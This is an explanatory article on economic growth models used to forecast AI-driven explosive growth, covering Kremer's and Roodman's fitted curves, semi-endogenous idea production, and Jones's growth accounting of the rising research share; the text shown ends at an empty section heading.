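# Research share, education and institutions in models that forecast AI-driven economic growth

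## How growth models produce a forecast

A growth model is a set of equations that link what an economy produces to the machines, workers and knowledge it has, and describe how each of these changes over time. Economists mostly use such models to explain why incomes rise and why some countries are richer than others. More recently, researchers have used them to estimate whether, and how soon, artificial intelligence could make the world economy grow many times faster than today.

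Two historical records lead to very different forecasts. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, without speeding up, and extending that record to 2100 gives continued growth of about 2% a year. Growth in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, has sped up. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extending that record gives another tenfold rise, to 30% a year, within a few decades.

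Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a slightly stricter definition that requires GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count.

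As growth sped up over the centuries, a larger share of people did research, schooling spread, and institutions began to reward invention and investment. How much these changes affect a model's forecast depends on where they enter its equations.

### Output, and why ideas are unlike machines

The core of a growth model is its production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A standard one is

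Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how much capital matters. At α = 0.4, roughly capital's recent share of income, 1% more capital raises output by about 0.4%.

Because α is below 1, capital has diminishing returns. Davidson gives the example of adding more and more good laptops to an economy. The early ones make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one. An economy that invests a fixed fraction of its output therefore reaches a point where new machines only replace worn-out ones, unless labour or technology is growing too.

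Technology escapes this limit because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. The economist Paul Romer built this property into growth theory in 1990. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) illustrates it with a spreadsheet program. Giving a million workers a computer each means making a million computers, but someone has to write the program only once.

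If an economy built an exact copy of every factory and staffed the copies with an equal number of identical workers, its output would double. The new factories could use the same designs as the old ones, so A would not have to change. If A doubled too, each factory would become more productive and total output would more than double. In the formula above, with α = 0.4, it would roughly triple. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It also means that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for machines the number per worker matters.

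### The idea production function

The simplest models assume that technology improves at some constant rate and leave the cause unexplained. Semi-endogenous growth models, which Jones introduced in 1995, attribute the improvement to people doing research. Their central equation is the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

The left side is the speed at which technology improves. R is research effort, which in the basic version is the number of researchers. This equals the labour force L times the research share s, the fraction of workers whose job is to produce new ideas. The constant δ covers everything else that affects how productive research is.

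The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast; if λ is smaller, some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is higher when existing technology helps researchers, as computers and the internet have, but it may be lower because earlier researchers took the easy discoveries. Semi-endogenous models require only that φ be less than 1, so that each further *percentage* improvement takes more effort than the last.

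The evidence for that assumption is fairly strong. If φ were 1, the growth rate of technology would be δ·R^λ, so it would rise whenever research effort rose. But in the United States, research effort has grown many times over since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. Computer chips show a similar pattern. According to Jones, the density of transistors kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling eventually took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s.

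To find where the equation leads, divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^(1−φ)

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, the bottom at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ/(1−φ)

The economy settles at this rate as long as research effort keeps growing steadily. If technology grew faster, the denominator would grow faster than the numerator and progress would slow, while the opposite would happen if technology grew more slowly.

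The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises technology. Notation differs between papers (Jones often writes β for 1−φ, and Erdil and Besiroglu write φ for the same quantity), but the ratio is the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives it without assuming power functions. The derivation is exact only while technology's growth rate is constant, so r describes past steady growth better than it describes an accelerating economy.

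*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated φ at roughly −2 for the whole US economy, assuming λ = 1, which makes r about 1/3. If the research share is constant and population grows by 1% a year, research effort also grows by 1% a year, and technology grows by a third of that, about 0.33% a year. In this model living standards grow at the same rate as technology over the long run, so they would take about 210 years to double, compared with 35 years at the 2% annual growth Americans have been used to.

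### A lasting change with a temporary effect on growth

Something other than population must therefore have driven most of the observed growth, and the research share is an obvious candidate. But a higher share raises growth only temporarily, unlike a faster-growing population. Suppose an economy's technology is growing at 1% a year, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, and its research share doubles permanently. Technology growth jumps to 2% at once. The faster progress then uses up discoveries sooner, so further improvements get harder and growth falls back towards 1%. By Jones's formula for the transition, half of the extra growth disappears in about 14 years. Technology ends up 26% higher than it would otherwise have been (2 to the power 1/3).

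This is a level effect, a change that raises output permanently but raises its growth rate only temporarily. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds the same division between level and growth effects in a related model, where population growth drives long-run growth while saving and research intensity mainly determine levels.

However, the temporary increase in growth can last a very long time. With φ = 0.8, the value Jones gives for computer chips, half of the extra growth would remain after 200 years. An economist with a century of data could easily mistake such a level effect for a permanent feature of the economy.

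### Inputs that grow when output grows

None of this yet produces accelerating growth. For that, the distinction that matters is how a model treats each of its inputs.

An input is exogenous if the modeller sets its path outside the model, for instance by taking population from United Nations projections. It is endogenous if the model's equations determine how it changes. An endogenous input is also accumulable if its stock rises faster when output is higher. Capital is the standard case, since more output means more investment. An input can be endogenous without being accumulable, for example population in a model where richer parents choose to have fewer children.

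| Type of model | Labour | Technology | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous (such as the Solow–Swan model) | exogenous | exogenous | output per person grows at the rate chosen for technology |
| Basic semi-endogenous | exogenous | endogenous, driven by the number of researchers | output per person grows at r times the growth of research effort |
| Long-run explosive | accumulable | accumulable | the growth rate itself keeps rising |

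Capital is accumulable in each of these models that includes it. The accumulable inputs together have increasing returns only in the last row, which causes super-exponential growth, where the percentage growth rate rises over time.

Suppose a model has one input, capital (K), output equals K^a, and a fixed fraction of output becomes new capital. Capital's growth rate is then proportional to K^(a−1). If a is less than 1, growth slows as the economy gets bigger, and if a equals 1, growth stays constant. If a is 1.5, the growth rate doubles every time capital quadruples, so each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and the infinite series adds up to 200 years, at which point the model's output becomes infinite. Davidson responds to the objection that this is impossible by arguing that every model applies only within limits.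 This one would fail at some physical constraint well before that date, but it might still be informative about the approach to it.

In the models that economists fit to ancient history, people play the role that machines play in models of AI-driven growth. Davidson analyses one that Michael Kremer published in 1993. Output depends on technology, population and a fixed amount of land. Income per person stays at subsistence, so any extra output feeds extra people, and more people have more ideas. If ω is the exponent on land, 1% better technology supports 1/ω% more people, and each 1% increase in population eventually improves technology by r%. This loop amplifies itself if r is greater than ω.

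This condition holds easily if r is near 0.32, the modern estimate, and ω, land's share of output, is 0.1. It narrowly fails if ω is 1/3, Kremer's high-end figure. Davidson considers the condition plausible, which seems fair, but increasing returns do not guarantee acceleration. Whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how tightly land limits production.

Some historical evidence supports the mechanism. Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions is a small sample, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

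### The demographic transition

From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children even as incomes kept rising. This demographic transition broke the earlier loop, in which ideas raised output, output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Additional output now made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Reinvesting output no longer increased the labour supply, and accumulating capital and technology alone did not bring increasing returns.

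Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900, as a semi-endogenous model implies when the number of researchers grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Another explanation is that discoveries became much harder to make in the twentieth century. Davidson tested this in several models by varying φ, which sets how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones, between 0.5 and −2. Across that range, growth accelerated when labour was accumulable, meaning that more output led to more people, and stayed exponential when it was not. This suggests that the change in population behaviour mattered more than the falling productivity of research.

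He remains uncertain, with good reason. Most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a single structural change around the industrial revolution rather than a smooth acceleration, and the ancient data are too poor to decide between the two. Still, the demographic account explains why AI matters so much to these forecasts, since machines able to do workers' jobs would be a kind of labour that output can buy. Without such machines, growth is expected to slow. Population growth is declining worldwide, and Jones shows that if the number of researchers shrank at a constant rate, technology would approach a ceiling.

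### Three changes that population does not explain

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses the same idea production function, estimates that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. At r = 1/3, this implies technology growth of about 1.4% a year, close to the 1.3% that Jones reports for US productivity since the 1950s. This agreement is not an independent test, because economists estimate r from much the same data. A labour force growing by 1% a year cannot by itself produce 4.3% growth in research effort.

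Part of the difference came from a rise in the research share s, which made research effort grow faster than the number of workers. Education also spread, which made each worker more productive and may have made each researcher more inventive. Institutions changed too. Patents, prizes, property rights and public funding affect how much of output pays for invention, and therefore affect s. They may also affect how much technology a given amount of research yields, which is δ in the equation and is assumed to be constant.

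A modeller can treat research share, education and institutions each as a constant, a one-off change or a variable that rises with output. A modeller who holds a driver constant implicitly assumes that its past influence will continue. Treating it as a one-off change means that its contribution to growth must eventually run out. If it rises whenever output rises, it belongs in the model's feedback loop, and leaving it out understates how strongly growth reinforces itself. The same historical record can support quite different dates for explosive growth depending on the treatment chosen, so modellers need evidence on which treatment suits each driver.

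## What is hidden in a curve fitted to world output

A single curve fitted to thousands of years of growth combines the effects of everything that changed in that time into a few parameters. Michael Kremer fitted such a curve to world population in 1993, and David Roodman fitted one to world output in 2020. Both treat the research share, schooling and institutions as constant.

### An equal chance of inventing

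Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then make twice as many discoveries, so

growth rate of A = g · L

where L is population and g is research productivity per person. In terms of the idea production function, Kremer sets λ = 1 and φ = 1 and lets the whole population stand for research effort. The research share has become part of the constant g. Kremer is open about this: in his introduction, more people bring faster progress if the share of resources going to research stays the same.

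g also includes the effect of institutions. Kremer accepts that political and economic institutions affect how inventive people are, and that over short periods they may matter more than population does. His long-run argument requires only that they vary independently of population. If institutions improved as populations grew, his estimate of population's effect would include theirs.

Kremer adds to this the Malthusian assumption that technology limits population, so the growth rate of population should be proportional to population itself. His series starts with 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BCE and reaches 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE, 900 million in 1800 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Annual population growth rises from about 0.0003% at the start to about 2% in the 1960s. In his basic regression, each extra billion people is associated with about half a percentage point more annual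 growth, and fitted growth is close to zero at zero population, as it should be under the theory. Growth has fallen below the fitted line in recent decades, which Kremer attributes to falling fertility at higher incomes.

The comparison of isolated regions tests the theory without relying on the time series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. Kremer had no population counts for each region then, so he used land area as a stand-in. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36, mainland Australia 0.026 and Tasmania between 0.018 and 0.074, depending on the estimate, while Flinders Island had no inhabitants. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the probability of the five regions falling in the predicted order would be 1 in 120.

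Kremer's model matches the ranking of the regions' population densities better than the densities themselves. When Kremer set it to reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, it predicted about a sixth of the Americas' actual density. The comparison also can't separate the effect of having more people from the effect of a larger share of them inventing. Kremer cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who argued that larger populations allow more specialisation and more contact between thinkers. The Old World may have been ahead partly because a larger fraction of its people had time to invent.

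### Roodman's curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, moved from population to output. He built a series for gross world product (GWP) by multiplying population by income per person, in 1990 dollars. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplied 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 each to get $1.6 billion. GWP then rises to $78 billion in 1 CE, $274 billion in 1500, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019.

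His model has one variable, GWP, written here as Y:

dY = (c·Y^(1+b) − d·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+b))·dW

The term with c is growth from reinvested output, and the term with d is depreciation of what people have built or learned. The last term adds random shocks of size σ, where dW is the step a random walk takes in an instant dt. Each shock changes Y and therefore all later growth. In one simulated history takeoff comes thousands of years early, and in another it has not come by 5000 CE.

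Without the shocks, dividing by Y leaves

growth rate of Y = c·Y^b − d

The feedback exponent b measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. At b = 0 growth is exponential, and above 0 it accelerates. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.552 (standard error 0.049), so doubling gross world product raises the growth rate by almost half (2 to the power 0.552 is 1.47). A model with constant exponential growth fits far worse.

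How a method treats shocks matters because the observations are unevenly spaced, with 5,000 years between the first two and nine between the last two. Kremer's method attaches one random error to each interval, while Roodman's lets shocks accumulate over the interval. When Roodman tested both on simulated histories with a known b, the estimates of b had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.136 with Kremer's.

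The choice of data moves the result more than this precision suggests:

| Data | Feedback exponent b | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because language had by then changed how ideas spread. He prefers data at ten-year intervals because ordinary booms and recessions in the yearly figures can lower b. Both reasons are sensible, though he describes his preference as mild.

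Output in the model becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Explosive growth has to come earlier, and Davidson gives a median of 2043 for its first year, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Roodman does not expect infinite output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the same work, he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could spike or collapse.

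### Where the curve misses

Putting Roodman's estimates into the growth equation shows how far the curve differs from the historical record. The middle column below gives the growth rate the fitted equation implies at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Implied annual growth | Actual average annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% to 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% to 0.7% | 0.8% |
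| 1870–1913 | 0.7% to 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7% to 2.8% | 4.9% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% to 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% to 7.1% | 3.6% |

World output grew faster than the curve implies from the Industrial Revolution to the post-war boom, and has grown more slowly since. The earlier excess offsets the later shortfall, so the curve still passes close to gross world product in 2019. But the forecast starts from the curve's implied growth rate of about 7% a year, twice the actual rate.

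In a stricter test, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each date, then checked where that date's observation fell among the simulated outcomes. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were low. The nineteenth-century surge alone is weak evidence against the model, since Roodman gives it a two-tailed p-value of about 0.1. The run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence. If the model were right, the misses would be independent of each other, but a test of his preferred fit rejects independence (p = 0.007).

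Some persistent factor is therefore missing. Kremer found a hint of it in the population data, where he could detect a break in 1800 if he ended the sample in 1960. He suggested that research productivity had risen, either because society changed or because several related inventions came together. A rising research share could be part of such a change, but it cannot explain the recent shortfall, because research effort kept growing quickly through those decades. The demographic transition is a more plausible explanation for the shortfall.

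### Fixed fractions of output

A single-variable curve does not represent schools or laboratories separately, but Roodman also sets out a model with many inputs, which he uses to connect the curve to standard growth theory. When several inputs all contribute to one another's growth and the economy takes off, each comes to follow an equation like the one he fitted to GWP.

In this model, people reinvest part of output in each input. If X is the stock of an input, then

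dX/dt = f · A^(φ_X) · Y − d_X · X

where f is the fraction of output that goes into that input and d_X is the rate at which the input wears out or dies off. The exponent φ_X lets technology raise or lower what the investment achieves. Roodman illustrates the model with fractions close to today's world averages:

| Input | Fraction of output (f) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2.5% | research and development spending |
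| Capital | 25% | investment in buildings and equipment |
| Population | 20% | health spending, doubled to cover food and other needs |
| Human capital (skills and education) | 4% | education spending |

He holds natural resources fixed. His simulation starts in something like the Stone Age, with many people and little of anything else. The fractions never change, so the prehistoric population devotes the same 2.5% to research and 4% to education as a modern economy.

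Here the model assumes that research funding, schooling and institutions stay constant. A government that begins to pay for science raises the fraction invested in technology, and one that makes school compulsory raises the fraction invested in human capital. Patents and secure property affect how much people put into inventions and machines. All of these fractions must have changed over ten thousand years, but the fitted curve reduces them to the single constant c. Roodman describes the fractions as fixed "in spirit" and warns that fixing them does more harm in a model that explodes than in one that settles down.

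Roodman notes that the exponents φ_X can stand for a change, as technology improves, in either the quantity of investment or its productivity. He sets the exponent for human capital at 0.1 and the one for population at −0.1, so that as technology improves, parents have fewer children and educate them more. He calls the size of this effect arbitrary. He sets the exponent for technology at −0.5, meaning that ideas get harder to find. If societies spent a growing share of output on research as they advanced, that exponent would include the increase, and ideas would look easier to find than they are.

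### The hidden term

The size of this effect follows from the idea production function, with research effort written out as s · L:

growth rate of A = δ · s^λ · L^λ · A^(φ−1)

Before the demographic transition, population followed technology. If ω is the exponent on land, L grew in proportion to A^(1/ω), so L^λ contributes A^(λ/ω). With a constant research share, this gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/ω + φ − 1)

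Suppose instead that the research share rose with technology, as s ∝ A^m. At m = 0.5, for instance, a fourfold improvement in technology would double the share. Then s^λ contributes a further A^(λm), and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/ω + φ − 1 + λm)

The exponent is larger by exactly λm. Because output also followed A^(1/ω) while incomes stayed near subsistence, the same relation in terms of GWP is

b = λ − ω(1−φ) + ωλm

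Fitting the curve gives a value for b, but not for each of the four unknowns on the right-hand side. A lower φ can be offset by a higher m, leaving b, the fit and the forecast unchanged.

This leaves a very wide range open. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, the modern US estimate, an ω of 1/3 makes the first two terms cancel, so b = m/3. Growth would not have accelerated with a constant research share, and a rising share would have to account for all of Roodman's 0.55, with m around 1.65. That implies roughly a twentyfold rise in the research share between 10,000 BCE and 1700, which is large but hard to rule out. If ω is 0.1, the first two terms alone give 0.7, which exceeds 0.55, so a rising share is unnecessary and something else must have held growth back.

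Kremer noticed a related problem in a more general version of his model. He could not tell from the population data how much of the acceleration came from more people and how much from better technology. Even a model in which population had no effect on invention would fit if φ were about 4. He ruled that out because the doubling of technology since the war would then have made technology grow eight times as fast, which modern evidence contradicts.

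To separate λ from φ, he assumed that modern technology grows at 2% a year while population grows at 1%. This gave λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5, so returns to research, r, were 2, six times the estimate of about 1/3 from US research data. Much of the difference arises because his calculation attributes all progress to population growth of 1% a year, whereas research effort in the United States grew by more than 4% a year.

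Roodman's results contain a similar gap. From b he infers a φ of about 0.2 and concludes that ideas have shown no clear tendency to get harder to find over the long run. But he gets a φ of about −3 from US data for 1930 to 2015, using his own definition, which measures research effort by spending. The two figures cover very different periods and rest on different assumptions, so they need not agree. However, λ is 1 in his model, and the 0.2 is really φ + m, so some of the gap could come from societies devoting more of their output to research.

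The difference between φ and m matters a great deal for a forecast, because a research share cannot rise above 100%, so its contribution to b must eventually end. A forecast can allow for this by modelling the driver explicitly, as *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) does with a separate variable for institutions.

### How much the ancient data can settle

The data may be too poor to support any of these distinctions, since nobody knows what the world produced in 5000 BCE. The error ranges Roodman uses, which come from a database of historical population and land use, are ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700 and ±5% for 1900.

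He replies that these errors do not affect the estimate of b much. He gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. He also repeated the fit after shrinking every figure in line with its uncertainty, which cut GWP in 10,000 BCE to 37% of its original value. The exponent fell to 0.49 and the median year of infinite output moved from 2047 to 2050. Enlarging the figures in the same way gave an exponent of 0.62 and a median year of 2043. Kremer points out that random errors would bias the data against the pattern he found. If historians underestimate population at one date, growth to the next date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly.

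Davidson, who concedes that the ancient data cannot settle the shape of past growth, rests his case more on the mechanism.

These are reasonable defences of the claim that growth sped up, but they do not help to separate φ from m, because the ancient series contains almost no information except about population. Its source for early incomes, the economic historian Angus Maddison, gives world figures only for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500 onwards. For the years in between, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore has income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer. Even a more accurate count of ancient populations would not show how many of those people were trying to invent something.

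## The share of workers doing research

The number of inventors in 5000 BCE is unknown, but official figures on US researchers go back to about 1950. Economists can use them to estimate how much of modern growth came from a rising share of workers doing research, and how long that share could keep rising.

### Who counts as a researcher

The research share, s, is the fraction of workers who produce new ideas. The number of researchers is s times the number of workers, L, so it can grow even when s does not. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) counts the scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their number grew by 4.8% a year between 1950 and 1993, while employment in the five countries grew by 1.2% a year, so the research share rose by about 3.6% a year.

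R&D spending as a percentage of GDP differs from the share of workers doing research because it covers laboratories, equipment and support staff as well as researchers' pay. The United States spent 2 to 2.5% of its GDP on R&D when less than 1% of its workers were researchers. Spending and headcounts can also grow at different speeds. World R&D spending rose by about an eighth, from 1.71% of GDP in 2015 to 1.92% in 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). In the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, researchers' share of employment rose by more than a third, from 0.8% in 2015 to 1.1% in 2024 (OECD, 2026), although these figures are rounded and cover fewer countries than the spending figures.

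The OECD defines researchers as professionals who design or oversee R&D, including engineers and managers. R&D personnel, a wider category that also includes technicians and support staff, made up almost 1.6% of employment in 2024. The counts are usually in full-time equivalents. Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2025) explains that these measure the hours people spend on R&D, so someone who spends half of a normal working year on it counts as half a researcher.

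The figures come from surveys of organisations that perform R&D, so they miss the farmer who selects better seed and the artisan who improves a tool. They also miss some inventors in modern economies. The US definition covers science and engineering work that requires the equivalent of a four-year degree, and Jones points out that it probably excluded the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. His later review, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, adds that starting a firm is arguably research too.

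These omissions probably make the official figures exaggerate the rise in the research share, because invention has moved from workshops into laboratories, where statisticians can count it. The omissions would do little harm if informal invention had always grown in step with the official count. Suppose instead that informal inventors had always done the work of 0.5% of the US workforce. If the official share rose from 0.25% to 0.75%, the full share would have risen from 0.75% to 1.25%, an increase of two-thirds rather than a tripling.

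### The record since 1950

The official US share of workers doing research roughly tripled, from about a quarter of 1% in 1950 to a little over three-quarters of 1% in 1993. The space programme and the defence build-up produced a bulge between 1955 and 1975. The combined share for the five countries more than quadrupled, but the early part of that series is less reliable because Jones had only US figures before 1965. He assumed that the other four countries' shares had the same ratio to the US share in 1950 as in 1965. For the first half of the century, the evidence is only indirect, such as a steady increase from 1900 in the proportion of American workers who were engineers.

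Jones reports that growth in US research employment slowed from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% a year between 2003 and 2018. Growth in research employment across the OECD slowed from 4.1% to 2.8% a year over the same periods. If total US employment grew by 1% a year, the US research share would have reached about 1.1% by 2018, though this estimate combines two series that count researchers somewhat differently.

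The world share is much lower. The news service Science|Business, in *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8M*, reports that UNESCO counted 8.8 million researchers in 2018, 13.7% more than four years earlier. The world had more than 7 billion people, so there was a little over one researcher per thousand. Since somewhat under half of all people work, researchers made up about a quarter of 1% of workers, close to the US share in 1950.

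### What a higher share can add

With r = 1/3, doubling the research share once eventually raises the level of technology by 26%, but the extra growth fades. If the share keeps rising by 3% a year, it adds one percentage point (a third of 3%) to annual growth for as long as the rise continues.

If 1% of workers do research, that share can double fewer than seven times before everyone is a researcher. If the share grew by 3% a year, it would reach 100% in about 156 years. Technology would end up 4.6 times higher than with a constant share, a gain equal to about 78 years of 2% annual growth.

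The useful limit is lower, because researchers do not produce goods. In Jones's simple model, long-run income per person is proportional to

(1 − s) · s^r

The first factor is the share of workers left to make goods, and the second is the technology that the researchers provide. For r = 1/3, the product is largest when s is 1/4. Raising the research share from 1% to 25% would multiply technology by 2.9 but income per person by only 2.2, because about a quarter fewer people would be making goods. This one-off gain equals about 40 years of growth at 2% and would require an enormous change in how people work.

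These limits depend on ideas getting harder to find. The first endogenous growth models set φ = 1, which implies that growth rises with research effort, but US growth did not. Later versions avoid this problem by assuming that the number of product lines grows with the number of researchers, so research effort per product stays constant, and so does growth. Jones replies that research productivity has also fallen within individual products and firms, from semiconductors to crop yields, where these versions assume it stays constant.

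### How slowly growth falls back

When the research share stops rising, growth slows only gradually. If g₀ is technology's growth rate at that moment and g* is its long-run rate, the time it takes to fall halfway from one to the other is

t = ln((g₀ + g*) / g₀) / ((1 − φ) · g*)

Suppose the research share has been rising by 3% a year and the labour force by 1%, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. Technology then grows by 1.33% a year. If the share stops rising, technology growth falls towards a long-run rate of 0.33% a year, and by the formula it takes 22 years to fall halfway.

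| Years after the research share stops rising | Annual growth of technology |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33% |
| 10 | 1.04% |
| 25 | 0.80% |
| 50 | 0.61% |
| 100 | 0.46% |
| Long run | 0.33% |

The decline is slow because slower progress uses up discoveries more slowly, so the difficulty of research rises by less each year, while the growing labour force keeps adding researchers. A century after the change, technology is still growing about 40% faster than its long-run rate.

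The speed also depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. For values of r between 0.2 and 0.33, Jones found halfway times from 13 years with no duplication (λ = 1) to 82 years with heavy duplication (λ = 1/4). He also calculated that if the research share had stopped rising in 1950, productivity fifty years later would have been 17% to 32% below its trend, assuming r = 0.2. The usual swings in productivity growth would have made even this complete stop hard to notice in its first decade or so.

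### Three sets of accounts

To find out how much the research share contributed to actual growth, economists use growth accounting, which divides a country's growth rate among its causes. Jones began with a production function like the one used earlier, added a term h for workers' skills, and rearranged it to give output per hour:

y = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) · h · (1 − s) · A

The growth rate of y is the sum of the growth rates of these four factors. The equation uses the ratio of capital to output because better technology leads firms to buy more machines. It therefore attributes the growth from those extra machines to technology, and attributes growth to capital only if capital grows faster than output.

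The next step explains technology, which in steady growth grows r times as fast as research effort. Since research effort is s times L, that growth splits in two:

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of s + r × growth rate of L

Here s and L refer to the leading economies together, because Americans also use ideas from Japan and Germany. Jones measured every growth rate in the equations, then chose the value of r that made the parts add up to the observed 2% a year. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, extended the calculation to 2007 and used a broader index of workers' skills, which grew more slowly than schooling alone.

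In the later review, Jones looked at GDP per person instead of output per hour, which adds a term for the proportion of people in work. He also added a term for misallocation, the output an economy loses when people and capital are in the wrong jobs or firms.

| Contribution to annual US growth (percentage points) | Jones, 1950–1993 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | Jones, since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
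| Capital relative to output | 0.1 | about 0 | 0 |
| Education and skills | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Proportion of people in work | – | – | 0.2 |
| Less misallocation | – | – | 0.3 |
| Research share | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Growth of population or labour force | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Value of r | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The research share is the largest single item in every column. Population growth, the only item that can continue indefinitely in this model, accounts for about a fifth of growth or less. Jones wrote or co-wrote all three studies and they use the same model, so the columns do not independently confirm each other.

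The last column also rests on weaker evidence about research than the other two, because Jones inferred the growth of the research share instead of measuring it. He assumed that r was 1/3 and that the labour force grew by 1% a year, which explains a third of a point of growth. After he subtracted misallocation, ideas had to account for one percentage point, so he attributed the remaining two-thirds to a research share rising by 2% a year. He describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and acknowledges that a single number, the contribution of ideas, cannot determine both r and the growth of s.

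His figure for misallocation is also tentative. It comes from a study of the gains from declining discrimination against women and Black Americans between 1960 and 2010. Other researchers found that resource allocation within US manufacturing had worsened, although at least two-thirds of that change may be measurement error. If misallocation did not fall overall, the 0.3 points would be attributed to ideas instead.

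Economists who treat R&D as a form of capital usually credit it with much less growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, preferred an estimate of about 0.2 percentage points a year. Jones attributes most of the difference to two choices: many such studies leave out federally funded research, and the Bureau assumed that the value of past R&D falls by almost 9% a year. Without those choices, the same method gives between 0.6 and 1.9 points in the units Jones uses. His own total for ideas is about 1.3 points when labour force growth is included. This is near the middle of that range, though he places his results at the upper end of existing estimates.

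Jones also tested the possibility that official statistics overstate the rise in the research share. If the true rise was half as fast, the research share and education together still explain 75% of growth, and population explains 25%. But r then has to be 0.43, which he considers high. Within the model, it therefore seems fairly secure that population growth explains only a minority of US growth, but the exact contribution of the research share is much less certain.

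### Steady growth from temporary gains

US income per person has stayed close to a 2% growth trend since 1870. This is surprising if four-fifths of growth came from temporary sources, because growth might then have been uneven or faded long ago.

Jones explains this by distinguishing a balanced growth path, which an economy can follow forever, from a constant growth path, where growth is just as steady but depends on something that must eventually stop. If the research share rises by 2% every year, each increase gives technology growth a small boost that fades over the following decades. New boosts replace the fading ones, and together they add a steady two-thirds of a percentage point to growth. Growth figures would look the same if the research share were constant and the labour force were growing faster, so telling the two cases apart requires a count of researchers.

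This account works only if the temporary sources of growth rise fairly smoothly or replace one another at the right times, as happened once in the US. In the nineteenth century, much of US growth came from a rising rate of investment in physical capital. When that rise ended, growth did not fall, because education and research had begun to contribute more.

Growth has also been less steady than it looks on a long-run chart. Fernald and Jones give average growth of 1.76% a year before 1929, 2.50% from 1950 to 1973, and 1.82% from 1973 to 1995. Variation of that size is consistent with temporary sources of growth speeding up and slowing down.

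A forecaster who extends the 2% trend to 2100 assumes that the research share and schooling will keep rising, or that another source of growth will replace them. If all the temporary sources stopped, long-run growth in Jones's accounts would be about 0.3% a year.

### How much longer effort could grow

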